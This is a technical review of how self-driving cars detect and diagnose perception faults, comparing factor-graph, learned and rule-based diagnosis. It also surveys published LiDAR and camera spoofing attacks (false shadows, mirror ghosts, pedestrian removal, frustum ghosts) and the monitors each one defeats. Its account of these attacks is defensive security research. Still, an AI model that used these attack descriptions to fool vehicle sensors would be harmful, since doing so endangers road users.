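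Suppose the camera is wrong about a patch of road in 5% of cases and the LiDAR in 1%, independently. A test comparing them has a *p*ᵈ of 0.9 and a *p*ᵃ of 0.02 for each sensor. It passes 96% of the time if both sensors are right (0.98 × 0.98) and 9.8% of the time if exactly one is wrong (0.1 × 0.98). After a failed test, there is about a 49% chance that only the camera is wrong, a 41% chance that neither sensor is wrong, a 9% chance that only the LiDAR is wrong, and a less than 1% chance that both are wrong.

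A camera fault is the most likely explanation, about five times as likely as a LiDAR fault. That ratio comes entirely from the sensors' past error rates, because the comparison test is equally likely to fail whichever sensor is faulty. Relying on past error rates is reasonable if they fit the current conditions, but an average over all weather is a poor guide to how often a camera fails when facing a low sun.

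The third method trains a graph neural network on examples in which the true faults are known, so it can learn patterns that nobody wrote into the test models. Each failure mode and each test result is a node with a list of numbers. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of neighbouring nodes, then labels each failure mode as present or absent.

### Ten scenarios in a driving simulator

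To compare the methods, the researchers ran version 7 of Baidu's Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. The simulated car had a 128-beam LiDAR, a front radar and a front camera for detecting obstacles. They monitored four modules: one detector for each sensor, and the fusion software. Each module's output had three failure modes: a missing or ghost object, an object more than 2.5 metres out of position, and an object of the wrong class. Each module also had one failure mode of its own, for a total of 16.

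There were 18 tests, three for each of the six pairs of outputs. The test for missing or ghost objects compared the number of objects each output listed in the area both sensors covered. It can therefore pass when one sensor has missed a pedestrian and also reported a ghost elsewhere, although the position test should catch many of these cases.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck blocking the lane and two turkeys walking into the road. The researchers varied the weather and time of day and ran the tests every 0.3 seconds. This gave 1,650 sets of results for single moments and 1,590 for pairs of stacked moments. They kept a tenth of each (165 and 159) for the final evaluation.

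They also tried two simple rules. One marks everything covered by a failed test as faulty. The other uses a fixed ranking of reliability, with radar first, then fusion, LiDAR and camera, and marks the lower-ranked side of each failed comparison as faulty. This table gives the share of failure modes that each method labelled correctly:

| Method | Outputs | Modules | All 16 failure modes | All, two moments stacked |
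|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.72% | 83.03% | 93.30% | 93.60% |
| Graph neural network (GraphSAGE) | 96.46% | 81.97% | 92.84% | 92.71% |
| Fixed ranking | 94.65% | 85.61% | 92.39% | 90.18% |
| Smallest set of failures | 93.69% | 83.18% | 91.06% | 89.26% |
| Everything a failed test covers | 89.09% | 72.12% | 84.85% | 83.90% |

The factor graph did best overall, with 93.30% of its labels correct, but that still leaves about one wrong label in every set of 16. The percentage includes failure modes it correctly labelled as absent. Of the failures it reported at single moments, 85.22% were real, and it found 67.12% of the failures that occurred.

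The fixed ranking came within a percentage point of the factor graph and was the most accurate for modules. This may be because the camera was at fault most often in these scenarios. The ranking would do badly in a car with a tilted LiDAR, because it would mark the camera as faulty whenever the two conflicted.

Stacking two moments made the deterministic method slightly less accurate. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the faults that tests can trace if they behave as the model assumes. In these experiments, the graph's diagnosability was 5 with OR tests, 3 with Weak-OR tests and 0 with Weaker-OR tests. The deterministic method assumed Weaker-OR tests, so it had no guarantee of identifying faults even before stacking. Even a diagnosability of 5 covers only a few errors, because a camera that misses one obstacle counts as two failures, one in the module and one in its output.

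The factor graph was the best method for identifying faults, but the deterministic method was better at detecting them. At single moments, the deterministic method was right about whether there was a fault 89.09% of the time, compared with 76.67% for the factor graph. The factor graph can treat a failed test as a false alarm, whereas the deterministic method always infers a fault. The researchers therefore recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification. The factor graph is fast enough to use alongside the rule, taking 0.79 milliseconds on average for a single moment.

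The results come from simulation, and the learned methods appear to have trained on moments from the same ten scenarios used to test them. The deer simulation is a better test of a new situation because it was not used in training. In ten runs of it with different light and weather, the factor graph raised no false alarms, labelled 93.75% of failure modes correctly and gave an average warning of 7.54 seconds before the collision.

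In the run they describe in detail, the deer was at first too far away for the LiDAR. Only the radar and the camera covered that spot, so comparing them couldn't show which was wrong. The factor graph correctly identified the camera as the sensor that was wrong, probably because of the error rates it had learned in training. The deer then left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. Neither the LiDAR detector nor the camera detector recognized it, so both indicated an empty road and the alarm stopped for a few metres. The researchers suggest improving the test to reflect that an obstacle that leaves a sensor's view has probably not disappeared.

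### Using evidence from one sensor to break a tie

When two sensors disagree, a single-sensor check can help identify which is wrong because it covers only one of them. In a diagnostic graph, this check is a test whose scope includes only that sensor's failure. Antonante and colleagues include such tests in their framework, such as a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs to a detector.

For the car 8 metres ahead, the natural choice is Shadow-Catcher's test, which checks for laser points behind the car. It flagged 94% of fake objects and 6.9% of real ones, so a flag is about 14 times as likely if the LiDAR has detected a car that isn't there (0.94/0.069). If the odds were about 5 to 1 that the camera was the faulty sensor, a flag changes them to about 2.6 to 1 that the LiDAR is. If the test doesn't flag the car, the odds rise to about 80 to 1 that the camera has missed a real car.

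The odds depend on the assumed error rates, and Shadow-Catcher's are probably optimistic because a ghost caused by dust might leave a different shadow. But the calculation shows how a moderately reliable check on one sensor can settle which sensor is wrong when comparing the two cannot. A glare warning from the camera would similarly shift the odds towards a camera fault.

The car may need to act on the less likely explanation. Odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of a ghost still leave a 28% chance that a real car is 8 metres ahead, which is enough reason to brake.

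### Comparing each sensor with a predicted scene

Earlier scenes provide another kind of evidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes predicting the current scene and measuring how far each sensor departs from the prediction:

predicted scene = W(previous fused scenes, the car's own motion)

camera residual = D(current camera data, predicted scene)

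radar residual = D(current radar data, predicted scene)

Here *W* is a small predictive model, and *D* measures the difference between the data and the prediction. If the camera and radar conflict and one has a much larger residual, that sensor is probably at fault. The paper proposes this as an optional addition for cases where the conflict alone doesn't show which sensor is wrong. Like the rest of the paper's design, it is untested, so nobody knows how often it would identify the faulty sensor.

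The same idea would work with a LiDAR in place of the radar. In the running example, the LiDAR measures the nearest surface at 8 metres and the camera measures it at 16 metres. Suppose both sensors had been tracking a car for several seconds, and its past motion implies that it should now be 8.1 metres ahead. The LiDAR residual is then 0.1 metres and the camera residual is 7.9 metres. The camera has probably lost the car, perhaps because the sun came into view.

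If the road was clear a moment ago and nothing was approaching, the predicted distance is 16 metres. The camera matches this prediction and the LiDAR is off by 8 metres, so the car the LiDAR reports is more likely to be a ghost.

However, real objects can appear suddenly too. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a truck departs from the prediction just as a ghost does, so a sensor that correctly detects the pedestrian would get the larger residual. Some of Apollo's simulated scenarios included this kind of surprise. A large residual is better evidence that a sensor is wrong when the object appears in the middle of an open road than when it appears beside something that could have hidden it.

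The prediction can also contain errors, because it is based on earlier fused scenes. If fusion accepts a ghost once, the next prediction may include it, and the sensor that correctly shows an empty road will then have the larger residual. ADoPT has a similar weakness with fakes that it misses the first time. The risk may be greater in camera-radar systems, since the fusion algorithms in that paper relied heavily on the camera. A slowly degrading camera could distort the predictions and make a working radar look faulty. Predicting separately from each sensor's own history could reduce this risk, though a lasting fault would still affect that sensor's prediction.

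### When the tie remains

A robot can also move in ways that make its faults easier to identify. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to predict the test results under each possible fault, then updates the probability of each fault according to how well its prediction matches the actual results. The method also looks for movements that would make the predictions differ most. In simulation, a space robot turned to help distinguish sensor damage from poor visual conditions.

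This approach doesn't need duplicate sensors, but it assumes that only one fault is present and that engineers know how each fault affects the tests. A car in traffic also has less freedom to move than a robot in space, though it can slow down to give its sensors more time to observe the object before the car reaches it.

Sometimes the car doesn't need to identify the faulty sensor at all. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, propose constructing an alternative scene that corrects the suspected fault, such as one that includes an obstacle reported only by the radar. The software then predicts how traffic would move in both scenes and estimates

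relative risk = P(risk in the alternative scene > θ, given that risk in the perceived scene ≤ θ)

where θ is the highest acceptable risk. A high value means that the car's current plan looks safe only if the perceived scene is right.

In the example, a self-driving car travelling at 35 km/h would reach the reported car in about 0.8 seconds. If the software had followed the camera and planned to continue, the relative risk would be high, and the self-driving car should brake without waiting to find out which sensor is wrong. If the reported car were on the far side of a divided highway, the risk would be low, and the self-driving car could keep going while it gathered evidence.

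In a test on 100 perception failures created in the nuPlan driving simulator, the method's F1 score, which combines precision and the share of dangerous failures detected, was twice that of the best competing method. But the alternative scene has to include what is really there, so at least one module must have detected it. When the deer left the radar's view and neither the camera nor the LiDAR detector recognized it, the modules did not conflict, and the method could not construct such a scene.

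## How deliberate deception defeats each kind of monitor

Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to a monitor, so we can compare monitors by what each one forces an attacker to achieve. Without a monitor, false data only have to fool the detector. If the car checks shadows, the space behind a fake object must also look blocked. If it checks motion, the object's earlier movement must also be plausible. A learned model requires the false data to resemble ordinary data. A discrepancy monitor requires data from a second sensor to match the false data, or at least not conflict with them.

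A detector alone can stop a crude attack. In *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), researchers added false LiDAR points without tailoring them to the detector, and Apollo never reported an obstacle. The false points were far fewer than those a real car returns, and they covered a much narrower angle. A year later, Sun and colleagues used point patterns copied from cars and succeeded around 80% of the time. A monitor's detection rate is therefore of little use unless we know which attack it was tested against.

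### False shadows

Shadow-Catcher treats a gap in the point cloud as a sign that the object in front of it is real. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) showed that some detectors make a similar inference. Its attack, Shadow Hack, removes LiDAR points from a patch of empty road, and the detector reports a car there.

The cause is in the training data, where KITTI's annotators also labelled cars hidden behind other objects. Of the 28,242 cars the researchers counted, 332 had no LiDAR points and about 10% had ten or fewer. A detector trained on these labels can learn to treat a gap in the LiDAR points as a possible car.

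In simulation, Shadow Hack always succeeded between 11 and 21 metres. In outdoor tests, the PointPillars detector reported the non-existent car in every frame at 10 metres and in 98% of frames at 15 metres, but never at 5, 20 or 25 metres. A second detector, SECOND-IoU, reported it in 98% of frames at 10 metres and rarely or never at other distances. The attack failed against PointRCNN, which processes individual points. It also failed against detectors trained on nuScenes or Lyft's driving data, whose labels cover only objects that contain LiDAR points. The attack therefore exposes a weakness of KITTI's labels more than a general weakness of LiDAR.

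Kobayashi and colleagues also built a defence, BBValidator, which discards a reported object if its box contains too few points. With suitable settings, it removed the false car from all 111 attacked frames they tried and barely changed the detector's accuracy on normal KITTI data.

The Shadow Hack paper doesn't test its attack against CARLO, Shadow-Catcher or ADoPT. ADoPT would probably miss the false car, because it looks for points with no match in earlier frames and the attack adds no points. Shadow-Catcher's result is harder to predict. The attack creates the kind of gap that Shadow-Catcher looks for behind a real object, but a car's shadow can be tens of metres long, and a shorter gap would leave points where a real shadow would have none.

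In a simulated approach of 80 frames, the LiDAR detector reported the false car in 33 frames and the camera detector in none. The fusion rule accepted any object that either sensor reported, so the fused result contained the false car in all 33 frames. A discrepancy monitor would have found a conflict in each of those frames, but the study didn't include one.

### Mirrors

A LiDAR calculates positions as if its light always travels in a straight line. If a mirror redirects the beam, the LiDAR records a real surface in the wrong place. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used this effect to create ghost objects and to hide real ones from a car running Autoware.

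Autoware classified one ghost as a vehicle with 74% confidence. When the car drove itself at 8 km/h, it stopped for the ghost in every successful attack. In one set-up, the ghost appeared only when the car was within a few metres, which caused an abrupt emergency stop. In the hiding attack, a traffic cone vanished from the LiDAR data, and Autoware marked its position as free space.

Mirrors are difficult for single-sensor checks because the echoes come from the LiDAR's own pulses, so random timing and pulse fingerprinting offer no protection. The beams that create the ghost go no further, so the space behind it should look blocked, and a shadow check would probably accept the ghost. The hidden cone didn't leave a suspicious gap either, because the LiDAR recorded what looked like clear ground.

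The study discusses three defences, none of which checks shadows or motion. The researchers built one of them, a thermal camera as a second view. The ghost's position was the same temperature as its surroundings, and the mirror hiding the cone showed up as a cool patch on a warm road. But they show only one image of each case, and a real traffic cone might also match the road's temperature. They propose a monitor that compares the LiDAR with an ordinary camera or radar, but warn that a camera in poor light would cause the same kind of conflict between the sensors as an attack.

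### Making real objects disappear

An attacker who hides an object doesn't have to defeat CARLO, Shadow-Catcher or the other checks that examine only reported objects.

Removal attacks also work on some newer LiDARs. Sato and colleagues report that an attack several of them published in 2024, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, hid five cars despite random pulse timing but had little effect on LiDARs with pulse fingerprinting. Earlier researchers had attacked moving targets only at speeds up to 5 km/h, and none had attacked a vehicle controlled by driving software.

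For their 2025 study, Sato and colleagues had a person drive a car towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, at up to 60 km/h. They used the 2024 attack on one newer LiDAR and a refined version on another that has pulse fingerprinting. The table shows how often the detectors missed the pedestrian, with the attack figures for 60 km/h:

| Distance to the pedestrian | First LiDAR, no attack | First LiDAR, attack | LiDAR with fingerprinting, no attack | LiDAR with fingerprinting, attack |
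|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 24% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

A car travelling at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time, so on the first LiDAR the attack hid the pedestrian almost until it was too late to stop. The results for the second LiDAR are less clear because, between 20 and 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time with or without an attack.

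In another test, a vehicle running Autoware drove itself at 5 km/h towards an inflatable car. It stopped 7 metres short when there was no attack, but drove into the inflatable car during the attack. The vehicle detected obstacles with a LiDAR, and the study describes no camera that could have been used to check the LiDAR data.

Comparing sensors should help most against this kind of attack, because hiding a pedestrian from the LiDAR doesn't remove the pedestrian from the camera image. Sato and colleagues accept that cameras and radar could reduce the risk, but consider fusion far from sufficient because other researchers have found ways to attack those sensors too. They also doubt that extra LiDARs would help much, since an attacker could target each one. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, a second LiDAR greatly reduced the harm, but the attacker targeted only one of them.

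A single-sensor check could also catch some removal attacks if it looked for signs of the attack instead of testing reported objects. The laser attacks leave a distinctive pattern of random points. Sato and colleagues suggest detecting it with a measure of disorder, but they didn't test the idea. Such a check couldn't restore the missing pedestrian, but the car could slow down in response. It would probably miss the mirror attack, which replaces the cone with orderly data.

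### A ghost in line with a real car

The frustum attack in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* exploits how poorly a single camera measures distance. It adds false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance. The camera detects a car in that direction, so its view doesn't contradict the LiDAR data.

Three camera-LiDAR fusion algorithms generally accepted fewer than 5% of ghost objects that had no match in the camera image. A fourth, EPNET, accepted more, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

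The frustum attack worked against all eight perception systems in the study, five of which combined camera and LiDAR data. The researchers simulated over 75 million attacks on seven of these systems using the KITTI dataset. For nearly every real car between 15 and 60 metres away, at least one version of the attack produced a ghost, although one algorithm was harder to fool beyond 40 metres. These figures favour the attacker, because they count a success if any one of many combinations of distance and number of points worked, and an attacker on the road couldn't try them all.

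Some fusion algorithms allow only one object per camera detection, so the ghost replaces the real car. In one example, a ghost made of 20 false points replaced a real car with 238 points, and the car appeared about 7 metres further away than it was.

A discrepancy monitor could still catch many of these ghosts if it compared more than direction. Suppose the LiDAR reports a ghost car 8 metres ahead, in line with a real car 25 metres ahead. In a camera with a focal length of 720 pixels, a car 1.8 metres wide should appear 162 pixels wide at 8 metres, but the real car appears 52 pixels wide. The overlap between the LiDAR's box and the camera's box would be about a tenth of their combined area, far below a matching threshold of one half. A stereo camera could also measure the distance to the real car. The attack is most dangerous when the monitor accepts loose matches or when the false distance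 is close to the true one.

The study didn't run a discrepancy monitor. It argues that LIFE, Liu and Park's combination of three checks, would miss the attack because LIFE matches objects in the flat image and checks only a small set of points. Liu and Park acknowledge that LIFE can't detect false points behind or very near real objects. The study's argument is reasonable, but without a test we don't know how often LIFE would fail.

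The researchers tested three defences that use only LiDAR data. Depending on the detector, 92.3% to 100% of the successful attacks got past CARLO, and 90.3% got past SVF. With the four fusion algorithms, Shadow-Catcher missed 57.8% to 90.5% of the attacks and rejected 64.4% to 96.9% of real objects. In the most extreme case, it rejected almost every real object but fewer than half of the fakes, so acting on its alarms would have been worse than ignoring them.

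These results are much worse than the ones Hau and colleagues reported for Shadow-Catcher. The frustum researchers had to rebuild Shadow-Catcher because its code wasn't available. They think the results differ partly because the original test used hand-labelled boxes and partly because Shadow-Catcher's designers tuned it on the test data. An error in the rebuilt version could also have contributed.

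The three defences were also tested only against ghosts behind a real car, which blocks the beams that would expose the ghosts. If the ghost were in front of the car, as in the 8-metre example, some beams would pass through it and hit the car. CARLO checks for this, so it might catch a ghost that the camera can't rule out.

But an attacker can also make CARLO reject a real vehicle by placing false points behind it. In simulation, this succeeded more than 40% of the time for some objects 50 metres away. CARLO's designers had considered ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead, but at 30 metres CARLO distinguished ordinary ghosts from real cars no better than chance.

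The frustum attack can also get past a basic motion check, in which a tracker rejects detections too far from an object's predicted position. In a simulated intersection, the tracker accepted eight of ten false detections, which together looked like a car accelerating towards the victim. In a highway example, one second of false positions made the car ahead seem to pull away while the real gap stayed constant. Adaptive cruise control might then speed up. These tests did not include ADoPT.

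### When both sensors give the same false account

An attacker can also make the sensors fail together, so that a discrepancy monitor finds no conflict to report. Cao, Wang and colleagues did this in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021). According to *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, they designed a single physical object that misleads both the camera's and the LiDAR's detection software. The car can then fail to detect a real obstacle in its path.

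Neither the object list nor a check on data quality would reveal the error, since both sensors are working. But the object still takes up space, so a monitor that compares depth or occupied space could flag something solid on the road even if neither detector recognizes it. The attack also requires more knowledge than the frustum attack, because the attackers need the car's perception models or close copies of them.

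In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) considered two separate false signals that agree with each other. They edited 400 KITTI scenes to place a fake car or pedestrian 20 to 40 metres ahead, at the same position in the camera image and the point cloud. The detector reported 342 of the 400 fakes (85.5%). It found 88% of the fake cars, with an average confidence of 0.75, and 83% of the fake pedestrians, with an average confidence of 0.56.

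The study didn't test a discrepancy monitor, but given how the researchers edited the data, one that compares only positions should find no conflict. The 85.5% measures how often a detector accepts a convincing fake.

It isn't clear that the false image contributed to this result. The standard PointPillars detector uses only LiDAR points. Khan and Hasan describe a version that also receives camera data, but they don't report a test that changed only the point cloud. Because they took the fake objects from real KITTI scenes, a LiDAR detector might have detected most of them without camera data.

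A physical attack would also be much harder, because the two false signals would have to stay aligned with each other while the car moved, despite sensor noise and changing light. Khan and Hasan acknowledge this and leave physical tests to future work.

Their fakes might fail a single-sensor check. As they describe the attack, the false points are added to the real ones, so laser returns from the road behind the fake would remain. Shadow-Catcher checks for such returns, but its own tests covered only much closer fakes. A learned monitor might find nothing unusual, since the fakes have the shapes of real cars and pedestrians.

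### Which monitors have faced an informed attacker

Security researchers have rarely tested their attacks against systems that use sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 59 attacks on object detection or on the car's estimate of its own position. Only four of the evaluations included sensor fusion.

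The monitors themselves have faced very different levels of scrutiny:

| Monitor | What a fake must achieve | Tests against attackers who knew of it |
|---|---|---|
| CARLO | Appear to block the beams behind it | The frustum attack, and attempts to make it reject real cars |
| Shadow-Catcher | Leave a gap behind it | The frustum attack, and attempts to spoil real objects' shadows |
| ADoPT | Fit the earlier scans | No test with a fake that persists over several scans |
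| PercepGuard | Move like the object it imitates | Caught 99% in a simulator when it also used the car's speed |
| BBValidator | Contain enough points | None |
| LIFE | Match the camera's view | An argument that the frustum attack would succeed, but no test |
| The proposed camera-radar comparison | Match in depth, occupied space and speed | None, because nobody has built it |

So the discrepancy monitors in the table have a better record partly because nobody has tested them as hard. PercepGuard's result is encouraging, but it covers only wrong labels.

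Defenders can make an attack harder by comparing the LiDAR with a sensor the attack doesn't affect. Nagata and colleagues do this for the car's estimate of its own position. Their monitor compares the direction and speed of travel inferred from the LiDAR with those from inertial sensors, which measure the car's motion without sensing its surroundings. They report that it detects errors caused by spoofing with over 90% accuracy. When it raises an alarm, the car temporarily navigates by the inertial sensors. Attackers can disturb inertial sensors with sound waves, but Zhang, Luo and colleagues consider this difficult outside a laboratory. The monitor can't confirm whether another car is ahead, because inertial sensors don't detect objects.

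Zhang, Luo and colleagues also argue that defenders can exploit attackers' lack of precision and consistency. Tracking may filter out a fake object that appears in only a few frames, and a motion check may catch one that shifts unpredictably. This works only if the errors in the attack differ from those in normal driving. Otherwise, the monitor will also flag real objects.

### From test sites to public roads

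A successful attack on a detector doesn't always change how the car drives. Zhang, Luo and colleagues point out that Apollo smooths objects' tracks and may not predict the motion of a very slow object, so some false detections never affect its plans. They also think a ghost within 5 metres is hard to create against modern sensors and robust detectors. A moving ghost farther away may be more practical, because the software can predict a collision with it and brake.

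Sato and colleagues made a real vehicle running Autoware stop for a false wall while it was driving at 15 km/h, and it stayed stopped for as long as the attack lasted. But the vehicle had an older LiDAR without the random pulse timing that blocks such false objects on newer models. A human drove in their 60 km/h tests, so those tests show what the LiDAR and detector recorded at that speed, not how a self-driving car would have responded.

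None of these studies documents an attack on a car in public traffic. Sato and colleagues used a private road, Kobayashi and colleagues used private property, and Yahia and colleagues kept to a parking-lot speed limit. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to attacks on public roads, but say that companies such as Waymo may have unpublished countermeasures. Before publishing the results, they informed companies that use LiDAR in their automated cars.

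The studies didn't survey road incidents, so the lack of reported attacks in them doesn't show that none has occurred. An attack could also be hard to recognize afterwards, because a car brakes the same way for a nonexistent object whether an attacker or a detector error caused the false detection. Investigators might need the raw sensor data to tell which it was.

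## Combining the checks, and the cost of false alarms

Attacks and serious sensor faults are rare, so nearly all the data a monitor checks are normal. A LiDAR that scans ten times a second completes 36,000 scans an hour. If a monitor raises a false alarm on 0.1% of those scans, it raises 36 false alarms an hour. If a real fault occurs once in 100 hours of driving, there are 3,600 false alarms for every real fault.

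Even a false alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic. ADoPT had the fewest false alarms of the LiDAR checks that Cho and colleagues compared, but it still raised them on 4.5% of clean frames, which is 1,620 an hour at ten frames a second.

### Either monitor, both, or several scans in a row

Suppose a car runs a shadow check on the LiDAR and a second monitor that compares the LiDAR with the camera. Each raises a false alarm on 0.1% of scans and detects a fault in 90% of the scans that contain one. If all their errors are independent, the results depend heavily on the rule for raising the alarm:

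| Rule | False alarms | Chance of detecting a fault |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 36 per hour | 90% in one scan |
| Either monitor | 72 per hour | 99% in one scan |
| Both monitors at once | 1 every 28 hours | 81% in one scan |
| One monitor, three scans in a row | 1 every 28,000 hours | 73% in the first three scans |

Letting either monitor raise the alarm doubles the false alarms but cuts the missed faults to a tenth. Requiring both to agree works badly when the monitors detect different faults, even though its results in the table look good. A shadow check can't raise an alarm about a car that the LiDAR has missed, so a system that required agreement would never warn about such a car.

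False alarms from the two monitors may also share a cause. A badly placed LiDAR box can put the expected shadow in the wrong place and fail to match the camera's box. If one in ten of the first monitor's false alarms coincided with one from the second, the car would get 3.6 false alarms an hour instead of one every 28 hours.

Waiting for several scans in a row has a similar weakness, because errors are linked over time. Let *p* be the share of scans with a false alarm, *q* the chance that a false alarm continues into the next scan, and *k* the number of scans in a row that the car requires. Then

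false alarms per hour = 36,000 × p × (1 − q) × qᵏ⁻¹

The last row of the table assumes that *q* is no higher than *p*, or 0.1%. If *q* is 80%, perhaps because a confusing branch stays in view, the 36 false alarms an hour come in about seven bursts, and 4.6 of those last at least three scans. Requiring ten scans in a row would reduce this to about one an hour but delay the alarm by 0.9 seconds.

### Braking too late and braking for nothing

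Suppose there really is a car 8 metres ahead, and the self-driving car is travelling at 35 km/h, the highest speed from which it could stop in time. If the monitor waits for three scans, the 0.2-second delay leads to a collision at about 17 km/h. A half-second delay raises the impact speed to 27 km/h. If the monitor waits for ten scans, the self-driving car hits the other car before starting to brake.

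The danger from needless braking depends on how closely other traffic follows. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and can brake as hard as the car in front needs a gap of at least 15 metres at 35 km/h and 42 metres at 100 km/h to avoid hitting it if it brakes to a stop, but many drivers follow more closely.

We can compare the two harms directly. If a needless stop does harm *h* and a collision with the object does harm *H*, braking is the better choice when

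P(object is real) > h / (h + H)

If a collision would be 50 times as harmful as braking unnecessarily, the car should brake whenever the object has more than about a 2% chance of being real. The 28% chance that remained after a failed shadow check in the earlier example is far above that.

But at a threshold of 2%, up to 49 of every 50 such stops could be needless. The threshold should therefore rise when another vehicle is close behind, since *h* is then larger. The car can also respond in stages when it has time. For an object 60 metres ahead, it could ease off the accelerator if either monitor raises an alarm, and brake hard only if further scans support the alarm.

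### A comparison and an anomaly monitor on one car

The *Connected Dependability Cage*, published in April 2026, combines both kinds of check and lets either monitor trigger a response. Its "function monitor" compares the object lists from a camera detector and a LiDAR detector. It considers only objects inside a "safe zone" around the car, whose size depends on the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. It raises an alarm if the two lists differ on an object's class, distance or size by more than the limits set in a hazard analysis.

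Some such filter is essential. Cao, Jaber and colleagues found nearly ten disagreements per frame on nuScenes, of which only about 0.6 were within 10 metres, judging by their percentages. At ten frames a second, that would still be over 20,000 disagreements an hour, although many would be beside or behind the car, and better detectors would disagree less often.

The "anomaly monitor" uses only the camera, and looks for scenes unlike the training data with learned models such as autoencoders. If it finds one, the car switches to a simpler fallback that uses fixed rules instead of a trained network. The fallback clusters LiDAR points and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If the function monitor finds a conflict, the car instead drops whichever detector disagrees with the majority.

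The researchers tried both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they put a box in the road with a picture of a car on it. The camera detector labelled it a truck, while the LiDAR detector found only a few points and assigned no class. When the box entered the safe zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop. With only two detectors, there was no majority to show which was wrong. The box was a real obstacle, so stopping was right whichever detector was wrong, and the test doesn't show how the monitor would handle a ghost.

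In the second test, a person lay in the car's path. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. After the researchers retrained the perception model on that recording, it recognized the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Recording and retraining can therefore fix a known gap, but the model might still fail on a different person lying in a different place.

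These tests were qualitative and produced no detection or false-alarm rates. The researchers tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fallback. They plan to measure the complete system's performance on public roads.

### Switching from LiDAR to radar in smoke

*When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over*, from October 2026, tested a switch between sensors, but on a ground robot in tunnels. The robot makes two estimates of its position, one from LiDAR and motion sensors and one from radar and motion sensors. It normally uses the LiDAR estimate, and a monitor controls when it switches to the radar one.

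The monitor's autoencoder takes twelve measurements for each scan. Six describe the number and density of the LiDAR points. Others include the points' brightness, the age of the latest scan and the distance between the LiDAR and radar position estimates. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the autoencoder's errors on normal data exceeded it. At the LiDAR's five scans a second, that would be about 180 false alarms an hour, so the monitor averages the last 50 errors, which span ten seconds.

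An autoencoder can't score a scan that never arrives, so the monitor has a second rule that switches to radar if the latest scan is more than 1.5 seconds old. Either rule alone can trigger the switch.

In two runs through clear air, the robot kept using LiDAR, although the autoencoder had trained on clear-air data from one of those routes. In a run through dense artificial smoke, the robot switched to radar after 78 seconds, 52 seconds before the LiDAR scans went stale. The LiDAR position estimate became useless, typically 18 kilometres from the position the robot used, which stayed within about 1.1 metres of the radar estimate. The researchers had no independent record of the robot's true position, so the 1.1 metres measures agreement with the radar, not accuracy.

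They also retrained the monitor without some of its measurements. Leaving out the six measurements of point number and density delayed the switch until the 125-second mark, only 5 seconds before the scans went stale. Leaving out the distance between the two position estimates delayed it by 0.27 seconds. In this run, the LiDAR's own data provided nearly all the warning and the comparison with radar added almost nothing, so radar was useful mainly as a replacement for the LiDAR.

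Averaging over ten seconds suits smoke that thickens gradually. A car at 35 km/h travels 97 metres in that time, so a monitor for sudden dust on a road would have to respond much faster and would probably raise more false alarms. The robot used radar only to estimate its own position, but a car would also need radar to detect obstacles, which is harder with a sparse point cloud.

### A simple channel that guards a complex one

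The simplex architecture pairs a capable but untrusted controller with a simple one that engineers can analyse more fully. A monitor lets the untrusted controller drive until the situation looks dangerous, then switches to the simple one.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a Simplex architecture for a small rover. The complex channel uses LiDAR, a camera and a neural network that steers the rover. The safe channel uses only LiDAR, without a neural network. It discards points higher than the rover and reduces the rest to three distances, one straight ahead and one at 45 degrees to each side. As an obstacle gets closer, the safe channel limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover until a human operator allows it to continue.

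When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the safe channel triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds, the time between LiDAR scans. They also simulated an attack that doubled the neural network's speed commands. The safe channel reduced the speed where necessary, and the rover finished the course without a collision or a safety stop.

Nesti and colleagues kept the safety zones at the sides small to limit false alarms. The corridor was about 2 metres wide, and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They considered the small zones safe because the neural network normally drives at no more than 1 metre per second.

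The rover tests provide little evidence about comparing cameras with LiDAR. The network steered using the same three LiDAR distances as the safe channel, and the camera only looked for a QR code at the end of the course. Because both channels depend on one LiDAR, a fault in it could cause errors in both.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to a simulated car running Apollo. Its safety layer uses an older LiDAR algorithm that separates obstacles from the road by geometry. The layer compares these obstacles with Apollo's list and brakes if Apollo has missed one that the car could hit. This check compares two algorithms, not two kinds of sensor. Because the LiDAR algorithm doesn't need to classify obstacles, it could detect a deer that Apollo's detectors don't recognize.

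Because the algorithm follows fixed geometric rules, engineers can calculate the distance *D* within which it will always detect an object of a given height. This gives a maximum safe speed:

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

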